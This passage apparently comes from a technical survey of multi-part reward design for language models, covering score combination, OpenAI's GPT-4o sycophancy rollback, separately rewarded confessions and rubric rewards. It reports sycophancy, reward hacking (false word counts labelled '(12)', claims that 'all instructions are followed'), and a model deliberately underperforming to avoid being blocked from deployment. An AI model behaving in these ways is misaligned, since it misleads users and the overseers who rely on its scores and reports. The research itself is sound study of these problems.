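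Normalising each score separately doesn't help here. With equal weights, GDPO gives the two extreme answers advantages of 0.13 each and the adequate one −0.26, before the batch step. A policy that alternated between the extremes would average 5 on both qualities, compared with 4 on both for the adequate answer, but each patient reads only one answer, and half of the patients would get the wrong dose.

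Using the lower of the two scores as the reward can solve the problem, because the answers then get 0, 0 and 4, and the adequate one wins. The reward is still a single number, so the example counts against weighted sums, not against all single numbers. Tchebycheff scalarisation, one of the nine methods in Lu and Jiang's test, similarly concentrates on the quality that is furthest behind. It had among the highest final accuracies on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, with much longer answers. On IFEval, however, its responses collapsed to one token, so evidently training may not find a good compromise even when the formula can represent one.

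Vamplew and colleagues go further and argue that some preferences can't be expressed as a single number. Their example is a strict order of priority, in which accuracy always comes first and style only breaks ties. They are right when scores can take any value. But if both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, multiplying accuracy by 11 and adding style gives that order, so the objection matters less for rewards on a coarse scale.

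Vamplew and colleagues were responding to *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which hypothesised that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities that make up intelligence. Silver and colleagues accept that an agent may have several objectives, but they argue that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of them, as well as attitudes to risk. They see methods built for several objectives as specialised solutions that don't usually generalise. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry.

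*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that goals must meet for a single reward to express them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two kinds of goal that fail these conditions, those whose outcomes can't be ranked against each other and those whose values have no common measure. Labellers who can't say how much readability would make up for a wrong dose may have goals of this kind. A developer who adds accuracy and readability scores together still has to decide how much weight to give each.

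Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that learns from separate rewards can adapt quickly when priorities change, because it already has an estimate for each reward. A developer who stores only the total would have to score every response again after such a change.

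## OpenAI's merged rewards: the April 2025 ChatGPT update and separately rewarded confessions

The experiments on combined rewards used small research models, but companies also combine rewards when they train models for the public. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which made it flatter and agree with users far too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and partly blamed a new reward that had weakened an older one. In December 2025, it published a method that rewards honesty separately. The model writes a second output about its own answer, and OpenAI rewards that output only for honesty.

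### The update and the rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT models are trained by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

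The checks before launch mostly looked good. The model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts, including those about behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk for a while, but no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI launched the update because users had reacted well, and later called that decision wrong.

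The released model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which it supplied.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

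### How much the merged reward explains

OpenAI initially thought that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they had weakened the influence of the primary reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

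Suppose, for example, that the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and that each of three additions favours the flattering answer by 0.4. The frank answer still leads by 0.6 with any one addition but trails by 0.2 with all three, so training now pushes the policy towards flattery. A team that tested the additions separately would see the frank answer win every time. The example fits OpenAI's account only loosely, because memory and fresher data are not rewards, though they may have influenced the same behaviour.

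A thumbs-up also rewards the whole response, so it can't separate an accurate answer from one that merely agreed with the user. OpenAI's A/B tests also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. If users' ratings favoured flattery during training, they probably favoured it in the test too, which would make the test a poor check on the new reward.

OpenAI published neither the weights on its rewards nor any ablations, which would have retrained the model with one change removed at a time. Its account is good evidence that changes which look beneficial separately can combine badly, but it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the new reward. Memory may have contributed, since OpenAI saw it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The ratings may also have been more at fault than the way OpenAI combined them,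 and a reward that favours flattery would still favour it after being normalised separately.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that most evidence on RLHF and sycophancy is observational and doesn't separate a biased reward from the effects of optimising it. They work out what optimisation does to a given bias. In the notation used for DPO, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty is

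$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and the reward scores every agreeing answer 0.5 above every correction. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy agrees 29% of the time. Weakening the penalty to $\beta = 0.25$ raises this to 65%, with the same bias in the reward. At that setting, a model that started at 1% would reach only 7%, so the same bias does less harm when the original model rarely agrees with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues found such biases in learned rewards on many prompts, and propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy rising. The effect of $\beta$ explains how a small bias could have produced a large change in GPT-4o, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it did.

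### A second output with its own reward

Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI proposed confessions in December 2025. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method and its application to GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model.

As in ordinary training, the policy answers a prompt and receives a reward that combines correctness, style, helpfulness, compliance, safety and more. In some training episodes, a system message then asks the policy for a report on its answer. The report lists every explicit and implicit instruction that the answer should have followed, analyses whether it followed each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the report on whether the list is complete, the analysis accurate and the uncertainties covered, and this score is used to train only the report.

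In simplified notation, the update is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_{\text{answer}} \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{answer}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;+\; A_{\text{report}} \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{report}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $A_{\text{answer}}$ and $A_{\text{report}}$ are the advantages of the two outputs. The confession is thus a segment with its own reward, as each section of a report was for Xu and colleagues, but its reward measures a different quality from the rest of the text.

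Suppose the policy writes the drug answer with the tenfold dose and gets an advantage of 0.58. If it then confesses that it guessed the dose, the confession can earn a high reward, and the answer keeps its 0.58. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward, and keep what it gained from the bad behaviour.

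They expect the model to confess honestly because honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. In their example, a coding problem is so hard that a proper solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the reward model, so cheating is more likely to be rewarded. Denying it afterwards might also fool the confession judge half the time, but the model can instead point to the line of code that cheats. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, admitting the cheat earns more reward on average than denying it. Checking one admitted fault is also easier for the judge than searching an answer for every possible fault.

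### How often the model confessed

OpenAI tested the trained model on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke hallucination, rule-breaking, scheming and reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing what the developers intended). *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research paper, reports that in 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half of the times it misbehaved.

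OpenAI's headline figure is a 4.4% rate of "false negatives", averaged over the evaluations. This is the probability that the model both misbehaves and fails to confess, so it depends on how often the model misbehaves. If the model misbehaved in half of all cases, a 4.4% rate would mean that it failed to confess in about 9% of those cases, but if it misbehaved in only a tenth, the share would be 44%.

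The results for hallucination are detailed enough to work out the more useful rates. The table gives percentages of all responses across five evaluations.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2 | 2.9 |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0 | 42.2 |

The model admitted 93% of its hallucinations (39.2 out of 42.1). It also confessed to hallucinating in 21% of the responses that contained no hallucination, and about one in five of its confessions was false. The four figures add up to only 95.3%, but even if all the missing responses were unadmitted hallucinations, the admission rate would still be 84%.

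The effect of training is less clear than these rates suggest. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. When the model behaved well, training changed little because most of its confessions were already right. When it behaved badly, training made it more likely to say it had failed an objective and less likely to say only that it was unsure. Confessions got worse on one evaluation, which tested whether a model would deliberately do badly after learning that a score above 50% would stop its deployment. In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't admit why.

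It is also unclear whether training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before this training, and the OpenAI team found no deliberate omissions when they examined its failed confessions from that stage. The evaluations provoked bad answers rather than dishonest confessions, so there may have been little lying to remove. Training may have made the confessions more thorough instead. The team noticed that the judge used in training tended to give higher scores to longer confessions, and that false confessions rose slightly on some evaluations. However, a different judge graded the evaluations, using a question about the specific misbehaviour in each, so the improvement doesn't only reflect what the training judge rewarded. A better test would start with a model that lies when asked about its answers.

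### Training against a judge that can't count

Another OpenAI experiment comes closer to such a test. The model being trained had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and a weaker model that was bad at counting judged both its answers and its confessions. The model being trained learned to put the required number in brackets after a sentence, regardless of the sentence's real length. One opening sentence labelled "(12)" has 11 words in OpenAI's English translation.

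As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting wrong answers. The confessions became more accurate even though the same weak judge scored them, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures. This is the best evidence for giving honesty its own reward, since the model learned to confess honestly under the same judge that it learned to deceive with its answers. But OpenAI did not repeat the run without the confession reward, and a model that learns a trick might get better at describing it even without being rewarded for doing so.

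An independent replication with Qwen3-8B used the same kind of task, asking for five sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. A 4-billion-parameter model judged the answers, but a program scored the confessions by counting the words, so the honesty reward was much more reliable than OpenAI's. Over 100 training steps, the confessions became more truthful, while most answers still included false word counts. But the researcher couldn't get the model to discover the trick during training and had to ask for word counts in the prompt, so the model wrote false counts from the start, perhaps out of confusion.

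The replication also tested whether pressure would make the confessions less honest. They stayed honest when the prompt mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers and when it threatened to reject failed ones. But when the prompt ordered the model to claim full compliance, the model admitted only about 3% of its failures.

### Admissions that share the answer's reward

A developer could also leave admissions inside the main answer, but they would then share the answer's reward. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to admit when it had failed to solve an arithmetic puzzle, then trained it 20 times with GRPO, rewarding only correct solutions. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

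The whole-response reward discourages honest reports in this setting, because GRPO gives an admission the same negative advantage as the failed attempt around it. Feng and colleagues found this in all 517 groups where it could occur. When they exempted the admission's tokens from the penalty, the admission rate rose by an average of 19 percentage points, though across only three pairs of runs.

This effect doesn't explain most of what happened. The average rate of admission fell only from 68% to 63%, and half of the runs ended above the starting rate. Shielding the admissions also didn't reliably make the runs more alike. Feng and colleagues found that even rounding differences could push a run towards frequent or rare admissions, because the reward didn't specify which was wanted. A KL penalty applied only to failed responses roughly halved the variation between runs, but the model solved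 somewhat fewer puzzles. Rewarding admissions directly can also work, but only while the model still produces some to reward. Asking for a confession after the answer should make admissions less likely to disappear.

A separate report doesn't help much if it only repeats the answer. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave GPT-5.6-sol 100 logs in which a data query had never returned, followed by a question that required the missing data. The model had to answer and then fill in a structured record with a place for unresolved issues. In 30 cases, it noted the missing data in both the answer and the record. In the other 70, it left this out of the answer and marked the record as having no unresolved issues.

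Unlike a confession, Rocchia's record came in the same output as the answer, and no one had trained the model to fill it in honestly. The study can't show which difference matters. A language model also did most of the grading. Adding "Be honest in your response" to the prompt reduced the number of answers that ignored the missing data from 73 to 9. Most of the answers that changed still relied on the old data but included a caveat.

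### Errors that neither the model nor the judge notices

Confessions can't reveal mistakes that the model doesn't detect. OpenAI reports that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't detected its error. That is reassuring about deliberate lying, but many factual errors in long answers are probably of this kind. If the model treats the tenfold dose as correct, its confession won't report the dose as an error.

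The model can catch some of these errors by checking its work. In the replication, most false confessions disappeared when the prompt made the model number every word before reporting, and larger models more often counted without being told. But word counts are easy to check, while checking a drug dose may require a source the model doesn't have.

The honesty judge can be wrong too. Barak and colleagues assume that an admission is more likely to satisfy the judge than a cover-up, which is plausible for obvious cheating but less so for subtle faults. Suppose the judge detects a hidden fault only 0.1% of the time but misinterprets an honest explanation 5% of the time. If a confession the judge accepts earns 1 and any other earns 0, hiding the fault earns 0.999 on average and admitting it earns 0.95. The OpenAI team suggests giving the judge more computation than the policy and punishing omissions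 heavily. In this example, the punishment for a detected omission would have to exceed 49 times the normal reward, since $0.999 - 0.001 \times 49 = 0.95$. Making the judge better at understanding explanations looks more practical than a punishment that large.

Separate rewards also don't make the two outputs fully independent, because the same network writes both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that honesty training could therefore improve or worsen ordinary answers. It proposes confining that training to an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers switch off while the model writes its main answer. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in sharing the network, since the model can draw on its internal state from when it wrote the answer, including reasoning it never put into words. They see confessions as a complement to reading a model's written reasoning. A monitor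 given confessions often did worse than one given the reasoning, though confessions helped on some tests. A confession also tends to cover only what the developers thought to ask about.

A confession doesn't correct the answer. OpenAI accepts this and presents confessions as a monitoring tool. Monitoring is still needed. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reports that the company disclosed six new incidents of concerning model behaviour in September 2026, and that its models had hidden errors. A developer who reads in a confession that the dose was a guess can warn the user or ask for a revision. Lowering the original answer's reward because of a confession would be riskier, since it could train the policy to stop admitting its guesses.

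## Scoring against a checklist: Rubrics as Rewards

OpenAI's confession judge checks a report against a short list of requirements. Developers can score the main answer similarly with a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that usually have different weights. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions using a separate rubric for each prompt. Rubric marks show which criteria a response failed, but this method still combined them into a single number before each training update.

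### From a reference answer to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 scientific ones, each with a reference answer. A language model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) read each prompt and its reference answer and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. It labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric's two essential criteria are applying the formula and recommending about 150 mEq. Three important criteria cover the reason for a partial dose, the steps of the calculation and the patient's data. An optional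 criterion covers the meaning of one test result, and a pitfall covers giving the full amount without mentioning the risks.

A judge, GPT-4o-mini, marks each criterion $j$ with $c_j = 1$ if the response meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

The weights $w_j$ were 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The division puts every score between 0 and 1. This doesn't affect GRPO, the training algorithm in these experiments, because the division rescales the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same factor.

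Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. They compared it with implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one overall rating from 1 to 10.

### Results in medicine and science

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the main baseline was trained on the same judge's ratings from 1 to 10, given without a rubric. In relative terms, rubrics with implicit aggregation improved on this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench (5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors) and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions). GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so the gain there can't come from learning to satisfy checklists. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being correct and concise, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

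The comparison with the baseline isn't quite fair, because the model that wrote the rubrics had seen the reference answers and the baseline's judge had not. A smaller experiment helps separate the benefit of using rubrics from the benefit of seeing reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. All the rubric rows below use implicit aggregation.

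| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Overall rating, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Overall rating, judge sees the reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |
| Rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9 |

Showing the judge the reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric written without the reference answer added 8.1 points to the plain rating, so rubrics seem to help even without outside information.

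A rubric can help a weak judge considerably. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, it raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. But it made almost no difference with the 14-billion-parameter version (24.9% and 25.0%), so the judge's size doesn't reliably predict the benefit. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the policies, so some of the reported gain may reflect its errors.

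### Why one overall score beat the sum

Implicit aggregation, which asks for one rating, gave the best results overall. Marking each criterion separately gives a developer more detail, but adding up the marks produced a less useful reward.

There are several possible reasons. The weights may have been wrong. A judge that reads the whole rubric can give a low score to any response that misses an essential criterion, whereas in a weighted sum, other criteria can make up for the miss. The judge may also notice faults that no criterion covers, such as padding or contradictions. Or it may make more mistakes when it marks criteria one at a time.

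*Rubrics as Rewards* describes fixed weights as brittle and hard to tune. Weighting is the only one of these explanations it tests, and it does so only indirectly. Removing the importance labels from the rubrics raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the labels evidently added little. Even that difference may be noise, because another run, described in almost the same terms as the 37.2% one, scored 35.9%. The test also doesn't compare implicit with explicit aggregation, so it can't explain the gap between them.

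*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) keeps the criteria fixed and changes how they are converted into a reward. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and measured two scores on HealthBench. The coverage score uses the detailed criteria for each conversation. The appropriateness score uses separate criteria that doctors agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The table gives averages over three training runs.

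| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Separate marks, added | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Separate marks, added with other weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Separate marks, added, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Criteria in groups, where a group counts only if all its criteria hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score from the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Adding the marks together raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained policy wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in a long text. Changing the weights or shortening the answers didn't help much, so wrong weights probably don't explain why the sum did poorly.

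Grouping the criteria did almost as well as one overall score, which suggests that the main problem with adding up scores is that easy criteria can make up for a missed important one. But the judge read each group together and gave it a single verdict, so both the judging and the arithmetic changed. To separate these effects, a developer could have the judge mark each criterion separately and a program check whether the whole group passed.

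One overall score also recovered only 38% of the lost appropriateness. In science, where the rubrics require derivations rather than mentions, neither the overall score nor the grouping recovered more than 3.2 points.

Judges that assess an answer as a whole are not always more accurate than judges that split it into parts. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared the two methods. Assessing the whole answer was more accurate on two datasets, by 1.75 to 15.5 points, but splitting was at least as accurate on another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) favors marking each quality separately because of the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others.

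### A dangerous error that scores 0.75

Suppose the rubric for the drug answer has 20 points, 5 of them for the correct dose. An answer that gives ten times the correct dose but meets every other criterion scores 15/20, or 0.75.

The bicarbonate rubric has the same problem. Its weights add up to 5.3 (2 for the essential criteria, 2.1 for the important ones, 0.3 for the optional one and 0.9 for the pitfall). An answer that recommends 500 mEq instead of 150 but is otherwise right loses 1 point and scores 0.81. An answer with the right dose that misses two important criteria scores lower, at 0.74. The instructions for writing the medical rubrics define an essential criterion as one whose absence makes the response "invalid", but the formula only deducts that criterion's share of the weight.

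A developer could give the dose more weight or make it a veto that sets the whole reward to zero if the dose is wrong. Suppose GRPO compares three answers. Answer A has the wrong dose but meets every other criterion. Answers B and C have the right dose but earn 9 and 7 of the other 15 points. Each cell shows the score, then the advantage.

| Answer | Dose worth 5 of 20 | Dose worth 16 of 31 | Veto |
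|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong dose | 0.75, 0.87 | 0.48, −1.13 | 0, −1.14 |
| B, right dose | 0.70, 0.22 | 0.81, 0.76 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| C, right dose | 0.60, −1.09 | 0.74, 0.38 | 0.60, 0.44 |

With the original weights, the answer with the dangerous error gets the highest advantage. Giving the correct dose a weight of 16 makes it outweigh the other 15 points combined, so every answer with the right dose scores higher than every answer with the wrong one. The veto guarantees the same order, and here the two methods produce nearly the same update. If a rubric has several essential criteria, each must outweigh all the non-essential ones combined to guarantee this order.

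The two methods differ more when every answer in the group gets the dose wrong. With the larger weight, the answers still score differently on their other qualities, so the policy keeps learning, although it may learn to write more polished wrong answers. The veto gives every answer a zero, so the policy learns nothing from them, as can happen with the conditional rewards that NVIDIA used for length.

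The judge's mistakes also matter more with a veto. If a rubric has five essential criteria and the judge independently makes a mistake in rejecting each one 5% of the time, a perfect answer scores zero about 23% of the time ($1 - 0.95^5$). Vetoes therefore seem best for a few serious errors that the judge can check reliably, such as a wrong dose when the correct value is known.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used a veto at Huawei to train a model that answers questions about images. The reward is zero if an essential criterion scores below half, or if two or more are only partly met. A program checks any criterion that has a definite answer, which should reduce wrongful vetoes. With three sets of training data, the model averaged 77.7 to 78.2 across 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for training on the final answer alone. The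 method also changed several other things, so these gains don't show how much the veto contributed.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this more directly. Its full method groups the criteria and adds a veto to each group for faults such as delaying urgent care. Appropriateness was 36.8 with the vetoes and 34.5 without them. That gap is smaller than the variation between runs of the full method, so the evidence for the vetoes is weak.

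*AdvancedIF* (2025) used a stricter rule that rewards a response only if the judge finds it meets every criterion. In early experiments, the policy added statements such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead the judge. Adding two criteria that told the judge to look for this behaviour solved the problem in those experiments. *CARE* (2026) treats criteria against such tricks as vetoes.

### Points that the judge awards by mistake

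A policy can exploit a rubric reward by writing text that the judge wrongly accepts as meeting a criterion, or by meeting the criteria while getting worse in ways they don't cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately. The team at Scale AI included several of the researchers behind *Rubrics as Rewards*.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then scored the same responses against the same rubrics. The panel's scores were not used in training, so any gap between them and the training judge's scores comes from how the judges applied the rubrics.

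Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the policy had just begun to satisfy according to the training judge. The exploitation rate is the share of these new points, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

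With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, most of the policy's new points were eventually undeserved. The true rates may be higher, because a point counted as undeserved only if every panel judge rejected it. But a rising rate doesn't by itself prove that the policy was getting better at fooling the judge, since random marking errors make up a larger share of new points once a policy runs out of real improvements. GPT-4o-mini's scores rose sharply while the panel's levelled off, which is better evidence that the policy was learning to fool it.

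The policy's HealthBench score also peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving. A developer watching only GPT-4o-mini's reward would have had no reason to stop training.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of the undeserved points by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response only implied or left out, and in 29%, it gave credit for a related idea or for being on the same general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of causes was similar. A criterion that asks for both a dose and a daily maximum is therefore more likely to earn an undeserved point than two separate criteria.

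According to *MetaRubric* (2026), such errors matter under GRPO because a response that omits a required action can score as high as one that includes it, or higher. Training may then reinforce vague statements instead of specific advice. Adding up the marks can make this worse when criteria depend on each other. For example, a response can earn marks for clearly explaining a dose even when the dose is wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) tries to correct this problem.

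### Qualities missing from the rubric

A more accurate judge didn't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare medical answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, the panel's ratings without the rubric changed as follows:

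| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

A likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded responses for including things, such as facts or disclaimers. Criteria of this kind made up 90.2% of the weight, and only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, but the share it met of the criteria for truth and unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers were longer and contained more false claims.

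This evidence is only a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes their explanation because changing how the criteria were combined restored some appropriateness without any new criteria. The two explanations are compatible, though, because a sum rewards extra material and a rubric without a criterion on padding doesn't penalize it.

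Judging without a rubric has problems too, because judges can disagree widely. When two judges compared science answers without a rubric in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained policy in creative and other writing. The medical finding is therefore fairly secure, but it may not hold for every kind of text.

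### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A rubric can also be too easy. If two good answers both meet every criterion, they get the same score, which gives GRPO no information about which is better. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that failing to distinguish the best answers matters far more than errors among the worst.

They use the same formula as Shapira and colleagues, in which training with a KL penalty multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the original policy's responses have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\beta = 0.1$. The share of the trained policy's responses that come from the top-scoring tenth is then

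$$\frac{e^{10} - e^{9}}{e^{10} - 1} \approx 0.63$$

The bottom tenth supplies less than 0.01%, so a reward that misranks the worst answers does almost no harm. A reward that confuses excellent answers with good ones affects most of what the policy writes.

Zhang and colleagues therefore refined their rubrics by having GPT-4.1 compare strong answers. It wrote an initial rubric, then added or changed criteria to separate two high-scoring answers. For one patient with serious symptoms, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer met. The "good" pairs of answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the "great" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Pro or a wider set of strong models.

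The first two result columns below show how often the rubric's scores agreed with GPT-4.1's own preference on pairs of stronger and weaker answers. The last two show how medical policies trained from Qwen3-8B-Base performed, with the win rate measured against Qwen3-8B and judged by GPT-4.1.

| Rubric | Agreement, stronger answers (%) | Agreement, weaker answers (%) | Win rate (%) | HealthBench (%) |
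|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3 | 66.2 | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| Refined on one good pair | 42.2 | 67.9 | 22.4 | 29.1 |
| Refined on one great pair | 45.8 | 66.7 | 26.5 | 31.6 |
| Refined on four great pairs | 49.2 | 68.9 | 31.4 | 33.5 |
| Refined on four great, varied pairs | 47.9 | 69.8 | 34.4 | 35.1 |

Refining on one great pair helped more than refining on one good pair, which supports the theory. Refining on four pairs helped further, though this may be partly because the rubrics went through more rounds of editing. Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, so the 40.3% doesn't mean the initial rubric was worse than guessing.

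GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged which responses won, so the HealthBench scores are more independent evidence. With the refined rubrics, the policy could also train for longer before it got worse. But many useful refinements, like the one about imaging, reward more content. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest also adding criteria for accuracy and brevity.

### From failed criteria to words in the answer

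Rubrics recover some of the information that a single score hides. If the judge marks correctly, a developer can see that an answer failed on the dose and passed on clarity. But a failed criterion seldom shows where in the text the failure occurred, unless the developer applies the criterion to one section at a time, as Xu and colleagues did with their research reports.

Most training methods then combine the separate marks into one score and discard them. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes adding or averaging the marks as the default. An answer that loses 5 of its 20 points for a wrong dose therefore gets the same GRPO advantage as one that loses 5 for poor organisation.

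Two methods from 2026 keep the marks separate for longer. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a model to estimate which tokens matter to each criterion, so two responses with the same rubric score can receive different updates. It reports better instruction-following than its baselines. *CoCA* (2026) gives each criterion its own positive or negative credit, $A_j$, and spreads it over the response's $T$ tokens so that the average stays the same:

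$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{j,t} = A_j$$

Here $C_{j,t}$ is the credit that token $t$ receives for criterion $j$. Suppose a 600-token answer gets a credit of −1 for its wrong dose, and 30 of its tokens state that dose. Those 30 tokens could receive −20 each and the rest zero, which would penalize only the mistake.

As with Text2Grad's word-level rewards, this works only when the answer contains the fault, and not when it leaves out a warning.

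## How much a model can learn from one number per response

Scoring every paragraph or criterion separately costs money and gives a judge more chances to make mistakes. It is worth doing only if a single number gives the policy too little useful information, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

### Counting the bits

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a response passes a test with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

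$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That comes to 1 bit when half of the attempts pass, 0.47 when 10% pass and 0.08 when 1% pass, because an expected failure tells you very little. Rare successes cause GRPO a further problem. In a group of 64 responses with a 1% pass rate, there is a 53% chance that none of them passes, and then every advantage is zero.

| Feedback on a six-paragraph answer | Most bits it can carry |
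|---|---|
| Pass or fail, when 1% of attempts pass | 0.08 |
| Pass or fail, when 50% pass | 1 |
| Which one of the six paragraphs is faulty | 2.6 |
| A total mark from 0 to 30 | 5.0 |
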